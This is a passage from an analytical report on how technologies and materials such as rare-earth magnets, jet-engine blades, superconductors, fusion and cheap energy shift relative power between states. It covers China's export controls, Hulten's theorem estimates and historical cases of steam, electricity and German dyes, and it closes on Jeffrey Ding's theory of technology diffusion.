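General Motors and Japan's Sumitomo Special Metals independently invented the neodymium magnet in the early 1980s. GM set up a subsidiary in Indiana, Magnequench, and sold it in 1995 to investors including two Chinese companies with state ties. Within a decade, the owners had closed the Indiana plants and moved production to China. China also had the ore and accepted the pollution from refining it. It now makes more than 90 percent of these magnets and, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), refines a similar share of rare earths, the group of 17 metals that includes neodymium.

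Taking over an industry in this way does not guarantee large profits. China's biggest solar manufacturers lost billions of dollars in 2024 because they had built far more capacity than the world could use. China gained relative power by controlling something that other states' factories could not do without.

### What China has done with its magnets

If China stopped exporting solar panels, installed panels would keep working for decades, but a carmaker that runs out of magnets has to stop its assembly line within weeks. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths and of magnets containing them. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. Magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago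 for a week. In early July, as part of a truce, Washington lifted its recent restrictions on selling China chip-design software and jet-engine parts.

China announced broader controls in October 2025. According to Global Rift, they were the first to reach products that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths, a kind of control the United States had long applied to semiconductors. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that they also covered lithium-battery technology. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused these controls for a year but kept the April licensing in place. In November 2026 it extended the pause by two months, to 10 January 2027.

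China has done the same with other metals. It banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in 2024, then suspended the ban and later extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. But Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) notes that China still bans exports of dual-use goods to American military users.

China's hold on magnets won it concessions from the strongest economy in the world without the use of force. That is a real gain in relative power, but it may be temporary. After a dispute in 2010 interrupted its supply, Japan cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over roughly a decade. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The deal includes a large magnet factory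 that is due to start up in 2028.

### A lead that lasted

A turbine blade in a jet engine sits in gas hotter than the melting point of its metal, and spins so fast that it pulls on its root with a force of several tonnes. Ordinary metal consists of many small crystals, and a hot blade tends to creep and crack along the boundaries between them. In the 1960s engineers at Pratt & Whitney, an American engine maker, worked out how to cast a blade as a single crystal. They lowered the mould slowly out of the furnace so that the metal solidified from the bottom up, passing through a spiral channel too narrow for more than one crystal. Airliners began to fly with such blades in the early 1980s.

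More than forty years later, only a few countries can make the best ones, chiefly the United States, Britain, France and Russia. China has spent heavily to catch up, and its military engines have improved a good deal. But it powered its first J-20 stealth fighters with Russian engines, and its C919 airliner, which entered service in 2023, uses engines from an American-French joint venture. The shipments that Washington stopped and then released in 2025 included some for the C919.

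A newcomer can find the alloys in patents and cut open a used turbine blade, but it lacks tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by doing and that documents do not fully convey. A modern blade is hollow, and its cooling passages form around a ceramic core that must survive hours in liquid metal and then dissolve. Foundry workers have learned by scrapping blades how far the core shifts, how fast to lower a mould of a given shape, and which faint mark on the surface means that a second crystal grain has formed. A newcomer has to scrap its own blades to learn this, and then run engines for thousands of hours to find its remaining mistakes.

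Making solar cells takes know-how too, but much of it came built into machines that European companies would sell to anyone. Western governments, by contrast, restrict exports of the technology for casting jet engine blades. A latecomer in solar could also move down the learning curve quickly, by producing more in a few years than all earlier manufacturers had. That is hard in jet engines because the market is small and old, the leading companies have decades of production behind them, and airlines will not buy a slightly worse engine. A new material is therefore more likely to give its inventor a lasting advantage if it is hard to make, has few buyers, and depends on equipment that nobody sells.

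### From a superconductor to a wire

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, discovered the first of the copper-oxide superconductors, which people call high-temperature superconductors although they still need cooling. The two men won the Nobel Prize the following year. By then researchers in Houston and Alabama had found a related compound that superconducted when cooled with liquid nitrogen, and newspapers were predicting levitating trains.

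But copper oxides are brittle ceramics, and the current they can carry from one grain to the next falls sharply if the grains are misaligned by more than a few degrees. A kilometre of wire therefore has to be nearly a single crystal. In 1991 researchers at Fujikura, a Japanese cable company, showed how to lay down an aligned base layer on a flexible metal tape, so that the superconductor on top grows in the same alignment. The superconducting layer is a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Companies could not routinely make the tape in lengths of hundreds of metres until about 2010, and it is still too expensive for most uses.

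Fusion has become the first large market for high-temperature superconductors, because a stronger magnet allows a much smaller tokamak. DeepMind's partner Commonwealth Fusion Systems demonstrated its first large magnet of this kind in 2021, 35 years after the discovery in Zurich. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, recalls that outside experts had doubted the magnets most. By August 2026 the company had tested 13 production magnets and found them practically identical.

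In September, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced a record order of superconducting tape from Fujikura. The American company was buying from Japan a type of superconductor that researchers in Houston and Alabama had discovered. China has built up its own supply. Li and Tao (2026) report in *China completes world's largest fusion magnet, clearing key hurdle for 'artificial sun'* that, after a successful test of a fusion coil in July, the director of the institute responsible said that even the superconducting tape was Chinese.

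If AI found a better superconductor, the time needed to turn it into wire would depend on whether it was another brittle ceramic or a metal that a factory could draw like copper.

### Fusion plants in late 2026

No fusion machine has yet supplied electricity to a grid. Physicists measure progress by Q, the ratio of fusion energy released to energy used to heat the fuel. Only the National Ignition Facility in California has exceeded a Q of 1, first in December 2022. Its lasers consumed more than a hundred times as much energy as they delivered to the target.

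The tokamak closest to passing 1 is probably SPARC, which Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts. In January the company expected it to be nearly complete by the end of 2026 and to produce its first plasma in 2027, according to Fortune (2026). By summer SPARC was about 80 percent complete, and Fusion Energy Base reported that construction would finish in early to mid 2027. SPARC will not generate electricity, but ARC, a plant planned for Virginia in the early 2030s, is meant to produce 400 megawatts, less than half the output of a typical large nuclear reactor.

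Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised about $4 billion, but its ARC plant still lacks permits and part of its funding. The plant would also have to make its own tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen used as fuel. A new British facility will test the method, according to the company's *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*. Another American company, Helion, plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, but TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) is sceptical of that promise. Fusion companies have raised $14.2 billion since 2021, according to Marshall's *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public* (2026), but nobody has proved the technology at commercial scale.

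China's nearest equivalent is BEST, a state project in Hefei. Its assembly was more than half complete in October 2026. Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026) reports that BEST is due to be completed at the end of 2027 and to demonstrate electricity generation around 2030. If both schedules hold, the Americans will finish their machine six months to a year earlier, and the Chinese may be first to generate electricity with a tokamak. Neither lead would matter much to the balance of power, because a single plant adds almost nothing to a large economy.

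If the breakthrough were a new kind of reactor, its effect on the balance of power would depend on who could build the next hundred. China has the better record with conventional reactors. It usually completes one in five to seven years and has more under construction than any other country. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost.

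### Which steps AI can shorten

After the search for candidates, AI could probably save the most time in testing. Argonne has software that uses many short tests to predict how a material will behave over a long period. In one case study it extrapolated twentyfold, so one to two years of data might support 30 years of use. A regulator would have to accept the prediction, and damage that begins only in the tenth year might not show up in the early data. But even a much smaller improvement, such as cutting twenty years of testing to five, would be valuable.

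AI could also raise yields by finding which of a factory's many settings is causing defects. This requires records from a running production line, and most of the lines that make batteries, magnets and solar cells are in China. The state with the most factories may therefore gain more from AI in manufacturing than the state with the best models. Cameras and sensors might also capture some tacit knowledge, though nobody has shown that they could replace a blade foundry's experience.

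Other delays have little to do with knowledge. Concrete has to set, a mine often takes more than ten years to open, and suppliers of large equipment have waiting lists. A fusion plant's walls must be exposed to neutrons for years before anyone can be sure they last. The learning curve depends on cumulative output, so a producer has to make the units, or at least enough of them for a simulation to stand in for the rest.

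A hypothetical material takes 20 years to reach large-scale production, with five years each for search, scale-up, qualification and building plants. If AI made the search instantaneous and cut qualification time by three quarters, the process would still take more than eleven years, nearly half of it spent building plants. A rival that started three years late but could build its plants in two years instead of five would begin production at the same time as the inventor.

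## How much power cheaper energy would add

If a state brought an energy breakthrough to mass production and halved the cost of all its energy, its economy would end up roughly 4 percent larger. China's economy gains about that much on America's every two years. States that depend on oil and gas exports could lose a far larger share of their income, and one of them, Russia, is a great power.

### From energy costs to output

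The 4 percent comes from Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains that if one part of an idealised competitive economy becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by the percentage gain times that part's sales as a share of GDP. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives the example of a technology that accounts for 20 percent of all spending. If it becomes 10 percent less productive, output falls by 2 percent. Complex supply chains do not change this result, because competitive prices already reflect what a little more of the good is worth to each buyer.

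Americans spent 5.6 percent of GDP on energy in 2021, up from 4.8 percent in the first year of the pandemic, according to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. EIA figures for 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up prices, show 6.7 percent. With a share of 6 percent, each 1 percent gain in energy productivity adds 0.06 percent to output. Doubling productivity takes about 70 successive gains of 1 percent, and 70 times 0.06 is 4.2. In general:

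gain in output ≈ energy share × ln(new productivity ÷ old productivity) = 0.06 × ln 2 ≈ 0.042

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For the United States in 2025, 4.2 percent of GDP was about $1.3 trillion, more than it spent on its armed forces. But if the armed forces received their usual share of about 3 percent of GDP, they would get only about $40 billion of that. Even spending the full $1.3 trillion on the armed forces would not let a state disarm a rival whose nuclear weapons could survive a first strike.

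In July 2026, the IMF forecast that China's economy would grow by 4.6 percent that year and the United States' by 2.3 percent (Fortune, 2026). If only the United States had the breakthrough, a growth gap of that size would cancel its gain over China in less than two years.

The gain is much smaller if only electricity gets cheaper, as it would with fusion. Americans spend about 2 percent of GDP on electricity, so doubling the productivity of the whole power system would add 1.4 percent to output. Power plants account for a little over half of that spending, and wires and billing for most of the rest. Halving the cost of generation would therefore add about 0.8 percent.

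China would gain more from cheap electricity than the United States. It used about 9.2 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2023, and Enerdata puts the industrial price that year at 8.9 US cents. At that price, China's electricity would cost about 4.5 percent of its GDP. The true share is probably nearer 4 percent, because households pay less and some of the power never reaches a customer. At 4 percent, doubling productivity in electricity would add about 2.8 percent to China's output, twice the American gain. If China promptly copied an American breakthrough in electricity, the United States could end up relatively weaker.

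### A five-year lead

No country can replace its energy system at once. Suppose the leader takes 20 years to do it, gaining the same amount each year, and its rival starts five years later and moves at the same pace. After five years, the leader is about 1 percent ahead. The gap stays the same until the leader finishes in year 20, then shrinks to zero by year 25.

The leader keeps whatever it built with the extra income from its head start, which totals about a fifth of one year's GDP. If it invests 20 percent of that income, which Baqaee gives as the normal American rate, it adds about 4 percent of a year's GDP to a capital stock worth perhaps three years' GDP. Since capital earns about 35 percent of American income, output would be about half a percent higher. This advantage outlasts the head start but shrinks as the new buildings and machines wear out.

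### Why the estimate could be too high

The calculation assumes that energy's share of spending stays at 6 percent as energy gets cheaper. The share would probably fall, because cheap energy is a poor substitute for workers, machines or land. An airline whose fuel costs half as much still needs as many pilots.

In the extreme case, people use no more energy per unit of output, however cheap it gets. If the price of energy halved, an economy that had spent $6 of every $100 on energy would spend $3 for the same output, and could produce about 3.1 percent more with the same resources. Even free energy would add only 6.4 percent.

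The elasticity of substitution is the percentage by which buyers shift towards an input when its relative price falls by 1 percent. The simple formula implies an elasticity of one. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) models 174 American industries and puts the average at 0.49, with 86 percent of them below one. That average covers all kinds of inputs, but if it held for energy, the gain from doubling productivity would be about 3.6 percent.

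Because energy is hard to replace, shortages do far more harm than abundance does good. Baqaee notes that oil sales rose from 2 percent of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8 percent in 1980, because buyers paid almost any price to keep their machines running. By 1980, losing a given fraction of the oil supply did four times as much damage as it would have in 1972. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, find that allowing for such effects almost triples the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. A state might therefore gain more power from protection against a cutoff than from cheap energy in normal times.

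### Why it could be too low

Hulten's theorem leaves out the extra investment that follows a gain in productivity. When output rises, people save and invest more, and the additional capital raises output again. In the simplest growth models, if capital earns 35 percent of income, an initial 4.2 percent gain grows to about 6.4 percent after some decades. Such effects can be large. In a model by Baqaee and Hannes Malmberg, a trade war cuts American consumption by 0.6 percent if the capital stock is fixed and by 2.6 percent if it can adjust.

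The theorem also weights each use of energy by current sales, so it gives no weight to uses that are still too expensive to exist. Making a litre of jet fuel from water and carbon dioxide takes roughly 20 kilowatt-hours of electricity. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $1.40, more than twice what ordinary jet fuel cost before 2026. At 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, it costs 40 cents, and a state without oil might consider fuelling its air force this way, though the chemical plants would still be expensive.

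The case for cheaper energy is less convincing for AI data centres. An AI chip costs around $30,000 and, with cooling and networking, draws about 1.3 kilowatts. Running it continuously for five years at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $4,000, so halving the price of electricity would cut the combined cost of the chip and its electricity by about 6 percent. Plentiful electricity would matter more if it let companies open data centres that now wait years for a grid connection. If AI then sped up growth generally, the benefit could be much larger than any calculated here, but most of it would come from AI rather than cheaper energy.

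### The shale boom

Shale is the closest recent precedent. From about 2008, American companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks dense rock with high-pressure water, to release oil and gas that nobody could previously extract at a profit. US crude production rose from 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 12 million in 2019. The average price Americans paid for energy fell by a third between 2008 and 2016, according to the EIA, partly because of a worldwide oil glut that shale helped create.

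In 2014 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that shale would make the US economy about two thirds of 1 percent larger in 2020 than it would otherwise have been. Hulten's theorem gives a similar figure. Oil and gas production came to a little under 2 percent of GDP in the early 2010s, so if shale had made it 50 percent more productive, GDP would have risen by about 0.7 percent. For a decade the United States was almost the only country using the technology on a large scale, because few others had its combination of suitable rock, pipelines and landowners who could sell the rights to the oil and gas under their land. Even so, the gain was equivalent to only a few months of the gap between China's growth rate and America's.

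Shale did more for American freedom of action. Imports supplied about 17 percent of US energy in 2024, half the 2006 peak and the lowest share since 1985, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *EIA reports that imports made up lowest share of US energy supply*. Offshore Energy reports that the United States also exported 31 of the 103 quadrillion British thermal units it produced that year. Growing American output made it easier for Washington to sanction Iranian oil without driving up prices at home. After 2022, American liquefied natural gas replaced much of the gas Europe had bought from Russia.

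A country that produces its own oil is still exposed to world prices, because its companies can sell abroad. American energy spending rose in 2022 even though the country was already a net exporter. But much of the extra money went to American producers, whereas Germany and Japan had to send theirs abroad.

### Who would lose

Oil revenue funds around 90 percent of the government budget in Iraq and Kuwait, and about 60 percent in Saudi Arabia. Oil and gas provided about 30 percent of Russia's federal revenue in 2024. Cheap fusion would first hurt exporters of coal and gas, such as Australia, Qatar and Russia, because little of the world's electricity comes from oil. Better batteries would be a greater threat to oil exporters than cheap fusion.

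Oil exporters' revenue could fall long before the new technology displaced most of their sales. Drivers and airlines barely change their consumption when the price of oil moves, so a small surplus can cause a large fall in price. In 2014 and 2015, world supply exceeded demand by about 2 percent, and the price dropped by more than half.

Earlier oil price collapses weakened exporters but did not always make them peaceful. In 1986 the price of oil fell from nearly $30 a barrel to about $10 after Saudi Arabia stopped holding back production. The Soviet Union, which paid for imported grain partly with oil, borrowed heavily and broke up five years later. Yegor Gaidar, who led Russia's first economic reforms after the breakup, put much of the blame on oil, while many historians give more weight to Mikhail Gorbachev's political reforms.

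Iraq came out of its war with Iran in 1988 deep in debt. In 1990 Saddam Hussein accused Kuwait of driving down the oil price by overproducing, and he invaded that August. Iraq's debts and old territorial claims also played a part, but this is the clearest case of a falling oil price contributing to a war. After the oil price collapsed in 2014, Venezuela's economy shrank by about three quarters, with mismanagement and later American sanctions worsening the decline. Russia went into recession in 2015 but still sent its air force to Syria that September. An energy breakthrough could therefore shift power away from energy exporters and, in some places, make war more likely.

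### What dependence has cost in 2026

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, for much of the year. About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil had passed through the strait, according to the IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*. Only Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had working pipelines that could carry crude around it. Prices rose, but the Gulf states could not benefit because their energy was trapped in the Gulf or the facilities had been destroyed (The National, 2026).

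IANS's *IMF sees Gulf economies shrink in 2026 as Hormuz closure bites* (2026) reports the IMF's October forecasts that Kuwait's economy would shrink by 16.7 percent in 2026, Iraq's by 16.0 percent and Qatar's by 15.6 percent. The economy of Saudi Arabia, which has export routes that avoid the Strait of Hormuz, would shrink by 3.3 percent. The IMF expects Kuwait, Iraq and Qatar to grow by 17 to 19 percent in 2027 as exports resume.

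The closure stopped Gulf states from selling oil that the world still wanted. A breakthrough that produced cheap substitutes would let them keep selling oil, but for much less, and reopening a strait would not restore the lost revenue. Real GDP values each barrel at a constant price, so it might hardly fall even as Gulf governments ran out of money.

Importers coped better than the scale of the shock suggested. IEA head Fatih Birol put the loss of oil supply at about 13 million barrels a day, or about an eighth of world consumption, compared with 5 million in each of the 1970s crises, Fortune (2026) reported in April. Since oil accounts for a little over 2 percent of world GDP, Hulten's theorem implies a loss of about 0.3 percent of output if the shortage lasted a year. Tripling that, as for the 1970s, gives about 0.9 percent. In October the IMF forecast world growth of 3.1 percent for 2026,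 down from 3.5 percent in 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of ‘split’ outlook*. Governments had released oil from emergency stocks, and producers elsewhere had pumped more. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that heavy investment in AI also offset the shock.

The IMF's July forecasts showed the value of America's own oil and gas. The IMF left its US forecast unchanged from April but expected growth in the euro area to slow from 1.4 to 0.9 percent. China did better than one might expect from its dependence on imported oil. About 80 percent of the oil shipped through the strait in 2025 went to Asia, yet the IMF blamed China's slowdown mainly on weak demand at home.

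The crisis is also giving importers a reason to use less oil, even without a breakthrough. *Hormuz crisis reshapes global energy outlook, accelerates electrification* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that 25 countries have announced new policies to promote electrification since February, and that Africa and Asia are importing many more solar panels and batteries. China, which makes most of both, gains customers. *IEA* (Evans, 2026) describes a new IEA projection in which the response to the crisis makes oil and gas use decline faster. Gulf producers are planning pipelines to carry another 7 million barrels a day around the strait, which would help them in another closure but not if their customers stop needing the oil.

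## Steam, electricity and chemicals: how economic leads formed and faded

Britain led the world in steam power for more than half a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. Yet by 1830 steam had raised output per British worker by only about 1 percent. Most of the gain came later, when French, German and American manufacturers were already building good engines of their own. Electricity was also slow to raise productivity, and Germany, which dominated the new chemistry of dyes, never became the most productive economy.

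### Two theories of how technology raises states

The older theory is about leading sectors, new industries that grow very fast, such as cotton textiles in Britain around 1800 or chemicals in Germany a century later. The state where such an industry starts has it almost to itself for a while and can charge foreign buyers high prices. The profits pay for more research, and taxes on them pay for warships. The state's position weakens once rivals learn to make the same goods. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers had become dominant through a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

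Jeffrey Ding proposed a rival theory in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. He argues that a state rises when its whole economy adopts a general-purpose technology sooner and more thoroughly than other economies do, regardless of who invented it.

Suppose one state invents a new motor and is its only maker for ten years, while another buys the motors and spends thirty years rebuilding its farms, mines and factories around them. If the leading-sector theory is right, the first state gains most, within those ten years, and its growth is concentrated in motor-making. If Ding is right, the second state gains most, towards the end of the thirty years, and its productivity rises in nearly every industry.

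The theories also lead to different policies. In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Ding contrasts a policy of cultivating a few brilliant inventors and guarding their secrets with one of training many ordinary engineers. He limits his claim to economic productivity, and argues from the historical record that states gain economic leadership first and turn it into military strength later.

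### How slowly steam spread

Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, gives these figures for Britain:

| Year | Steam power (horsepower) | Water power (horsepower) | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (1910) |

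Early steam engines worked at low pressure and burned a great deal of coal, so most mill owners with a river kept their water wheels. The engines Watt improved on needed about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Watt's needed 12.5, and the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed 5. Engineers knew early on that high pressure saved coal, but textile mills could not use it profitably until the 1840s, when better boilers became available. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills had almost half of Britain's steam power, and farms had hardly any.

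Crafts estimated steam's effect on growth with a method that resembles Hulten's theorem. Between 1870 and 1910 the yearly cost of a steam horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 at constant prices. Across the 9.7 million horsepower in use, that saved about £38 million a year by 1910, or 1.8 percent of GDP, which added 0.05 percentage points a year to growth over the forty years. Crafts then added the effect of giving each worker more engine power, and made similar estimates for railways. In total, steam added 0.01 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker before 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, 0.20 from 1830 to 1850, 0.38 from 1850 to 1870 and 0.21 from 1870 to 1910. Together, these gains made the average worker about 1 percent more productive by 1830, 13 percent by 1870 and 23 percent by 1910.

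These estimates leave out indirect effects, such as factories moving into cities because they no longer needed a river. Crafts thinks such effects were negligible before 1850, partly because inventors had designed the main textile machines for other sources of power. Counting these effects would probably make steam's contribution look even later.

The dates fit Ding's claim about timing, but they also mean that steam came too late to explain how Britain overtook the Netherlands and France. Ding credits iron machinery, which spread through many industries, and the large number of British workers who understood mechanics. He rejects cheap coal as the explanation, because the Dutch could also get it cheaply by the time iron machinery took off.

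Cotton, the standard example of a leading sector, does not explain much of Britain's productivity either. Wellisz (2024) notes in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund, that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later rise in GDP per person. Defenders of the leading-sector theory can reply that cotton goods made up about half of Britain's exports around 1830, and that foreign earnings may matter more to a naval power than average productivity.

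### What the lead bought Britain

The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated Britain's share of world manufacturing at about 4 percent in 1800, 10 percent in 1830, 20 percent in 1860 and 23 percent in 1880. By 1913 it had fallen to 14 percent, while the United States had 32 percent and Germany 15. Bairoch's totals include handmade goods from China and India. If only modern industry counts, Britain had 40 to 45 percent of the world's capacity in 1860, with 2 percent of the world's population (Bensimon 2023, *Artisans Abroad*). Britain's share of world GDP was much smaller, at about 5 percent in 1820 and 9 percent in 1870, according to Angus Maddison's reconstruction of historical GDP.

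Britain gained naval supremacy before steam contributed much. The Royal Navy beat the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805 under sail, and the East India Company conquered most of India with Indian soldiers paid from Indian taxes. Steam extended Britain's reach inland. In the First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, armed steamers towed British warships up the Yangtze, and China ceded Hong Kong at the war's end.

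Industrial capacity also let Britain recover after losing a technical lead. In 1859 France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship, the *Gloire*. Britain launched the larger, iron-hulled *Warrior* the next year, and within a decade it had the bigger ironclad fleet. On land, though, Britain's industrial lead gave it little advantage over other great powers. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, and Britain's army was too small to have made much difference.

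### The export bans

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its techniques at home. *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States* (Jeremy, 1973) lists ten major laws between 1695 and 1799 against the emigration of skilled workers or the export of machinery. Parliament passed one in 1719, after the financier John Law took 200 to 300 people, including workers' families, to France. Later in the century, recruiting skilled workers to go abroad could bring a £500 fine and a year in prison, and exporting machinery could bring a £200 fine, a year in prison and the loss of the machines.

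Workers and machinery left Britain despite the bans. Bensimon describes how John Holker, a Lancashire man, fled to France after fighting for the exiled Stuart kings. He settled in Rouen in 1751, smuggled in workers from Lancashire and introduced the latest British spinning machines. The French crown made him a nobleman in 1774. William Cockerill, also from Lancashire, built textile machinery in what is now Belgium, and by the late 1830s his family's works employed more than 2,000 people. English fishermen carried crated machinery across the Channel. Jeremy writes that Samuel Slater, who took British spinning technology to Rhode Island, decided to leave Derbyshire after reading that Pennsylvania had rewarded another immigrant for his machines.

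A smuggled machine was of little use to buyers who had never seen one working. In 1783 a spinning mule, a machine that spun many threads at once, arrived in Philadelphia from England, but a local builder failed to assemble it. Experts disagreed about what copying required. In the 1820s the London engineer Henry Maudslay told a parliamentary inquiry that the French could copy the latest textile machines from drawings in encyclopaedias. Manufacturers from Manchester and Glasgow answered that even a model would not be enough for a good copy, which required a full-size machine. Maudslay and the manufacturers may have had different workshops in mind, since he had developed precision metal-cutting tools that few others had yet.

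The French ironmaster Georges Dufaud toured a Welsh ironworks in 1817 and took careful notes on its methods. When George Crawshay, one of the owner's sons, saw a works that Dufaud managed in France, he told him, "You stole it from us". Crawshay married Dufaud's daughter the following year. From 1820 Dufaud also gained know-how by bringing over about fifty British workers. He thought their wages outrageous, but he later told a French government inquiry that his French workers cost more in the end because they burned more fuel and wasted more iron.

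Parliament legalised the emigration of artisans in 1824 but continued to restrict machinery exports. The Board of Trade received 2,098 applications for export licences between 1825 and 1843 and refused about 10 percent of them. It readily approved sales to India or New Zealand but was stricter about Europe and the United States. Joseph Hume, a member of Parliament who wanted to repeal the ban, argued that it would be wiser to export machines and keep the workmen at home. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, concludes that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce. Manchester's textile manufacturers had defended the machinery ban in the 1820s, but by 1841 many supported free trade, and Parliament repealed the ban in 1843.

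It is hard to tell how much the bans slowed Britain's rivals, because war and blockade disrupted trade with the Continent for most of the period from 1793 to 1815. Belgium began to industrialise by the 1820s, France after 1830 and Germany after 1850. Germany mined an eighth as much coal as Britain in 1820 and a third as much in 1870. By then, Bensimon writes, western Europe no longer depended on British engineers. Britain's rivals were therefore catching up during the decades when steam added most to British growth.

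### Electricity

Zénobe Gramme, a Belgian engineer in Paris, demonstrated the first practical industrial dynamo in 1871. Electricity gave American productivity its main boost about five decades later, in the 1920s. Crafts counts from the first commercial power stations and puts the delay at about 40 years, compared with about 80 years for steam after Watt's engine.

Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and more than three quarters in 1929. At first, many owners installed group drive, in which one motor turned several machines through shafts and belts, so the machines still had to stand where the shafts ran. With a motor on each machine, owners could arrange the machines to follow the flow of work, but an owner whose old building still made money had little reason to switch quickly.

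This delay rules out electricity as the reason the United States overtook Britain, because the American economy was already larger than Britain's by the end of the 1870s. Jeffrey Ding's explanation is that American industry adopted machine tools more widely. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss it in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable on his book in the journal *Asia Policy*. Machine tools cut metal to shape, and American manufacturers used them to make parts uniform enough to fit any copy of a product. Workers no longer had to file each piece by hand. The method spread from guns to sewing machines, bicycles and cars.

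### Dyes and chemical engineering

In 1856 William Perkin, an English chemistry student trying to make quinine, accidentally produced mauve, the first synthetic dye, from coal tar. The discovery gave Britain only a brief advantage (Zwirn, 2008, *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes*). German companies such as BASF, Hoechst and Bayer hired university chemists and set up research laboratories, and by 1913 Germany made about 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes. British textile mills bought most of their dyes from Germany.

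Dominating a leading sector does not necessarily make an economy the most productive in the world. Germany dominated one, but Ding told ECIPE that it never surpassed Britain in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined). The United States did, although it was sending its best chemists to German universities for their doctorates.

Ding's explanation is that Americans turned chemistry into a general skill. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology started a course in chemical engineering in 1888, and American schools came to teach the steps that most chemical processes have in common, such as distilling and crystallising. An engineer who learned them in one industry could apply them in another, such as petroleum refining or food preservation. The argument is more convincing for the 1920s and 1930s than for the period before 1913, when the profession was still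 small.

Germany's case also suggests that productivity is an incomplete measure of power. By 1913 Germany made more than twice as much steel as Britain, and it then fought Britain, France and Russia at once for more than three years. A state can therefore upset the balance of power without achieving economic leadership as Ding defines it.

The dye monopoly did not survive the war. The British blockade cut off German exports, so Britain and the United States had to build up their own dye industries. The American government also seized German-owned patents and had them licensed to American companies. By the mid-1920s Germany's share of world dye production had fallen to about half.

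### Objections to Ding's theory

Drezner now agrees that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he finds Ding's alternative of limited use, mainly because it works only in hindsight. Until someone can say in advance which technologies will be general-purpose, a government does not know which one to spread. He adds that if the gains take decades, the states that will win have already begun to pull ahead, and few politicians plan that far in advance. He also calls the book "devoid of politics", since Ding says little about who loses when a technology spreads or who might try to stop it.

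Ding replies that researchers can identify likely candidates before the technologies have their full impact. One method, by the economic geographer Sergio Petralia, counts how many different classes of technology appear among the patents that use a technology's vocabulary. This method would not help in the week somebody announced a new superconductor, because there would be no patents to count. It might help within five or ten years, which is still early if the main gains take forty.

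Ding concedes more on politics. He suggests that policies to spread a technology have weak support because many people each benefit a little, whereas the few companies in a favoured industry lobby hard. He thinks decentralised education systems may adjust better to new demands for skills, but he leaves that for others to test. He also acknowledges that politicians have short horizons, but says his job was to find the answer and that acting on it is up to them.

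Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen argue that Ding pays too little attention to the international system. States depend on foreign suppliers and technical standards, and a dominant power can block a technology's spread or allow it, as the United States did with China for several decades. They ask when and why dominant powers allow it. Britain's repeal of its machinery ban suggests that domestic lobbying and failing enforcement can both matter. Ding's reply does not directly address their objection, which weakens his theory most where a state cannot adopt a technology without a rival's help. For example, a country with many good engineers would still struggle to adopt a new motor if another country controlled the magnets it required.

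David Kang, also in the roundtable, thinks population matters more than Ding allows. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it can match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population is expensive for a state to support and police. By his figures, China's GDP was about 65 percent of America's in 2025.

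### What each theory implies for a new material

The leading-sector theory implies that a state that discovered a cheap room-temperature superconductor should guard the recipe and expect most of its gains early, from selling wire and magnets at high prices. These gains would shrink as rivals opened factories, and the advantage might last ten or twenty years.

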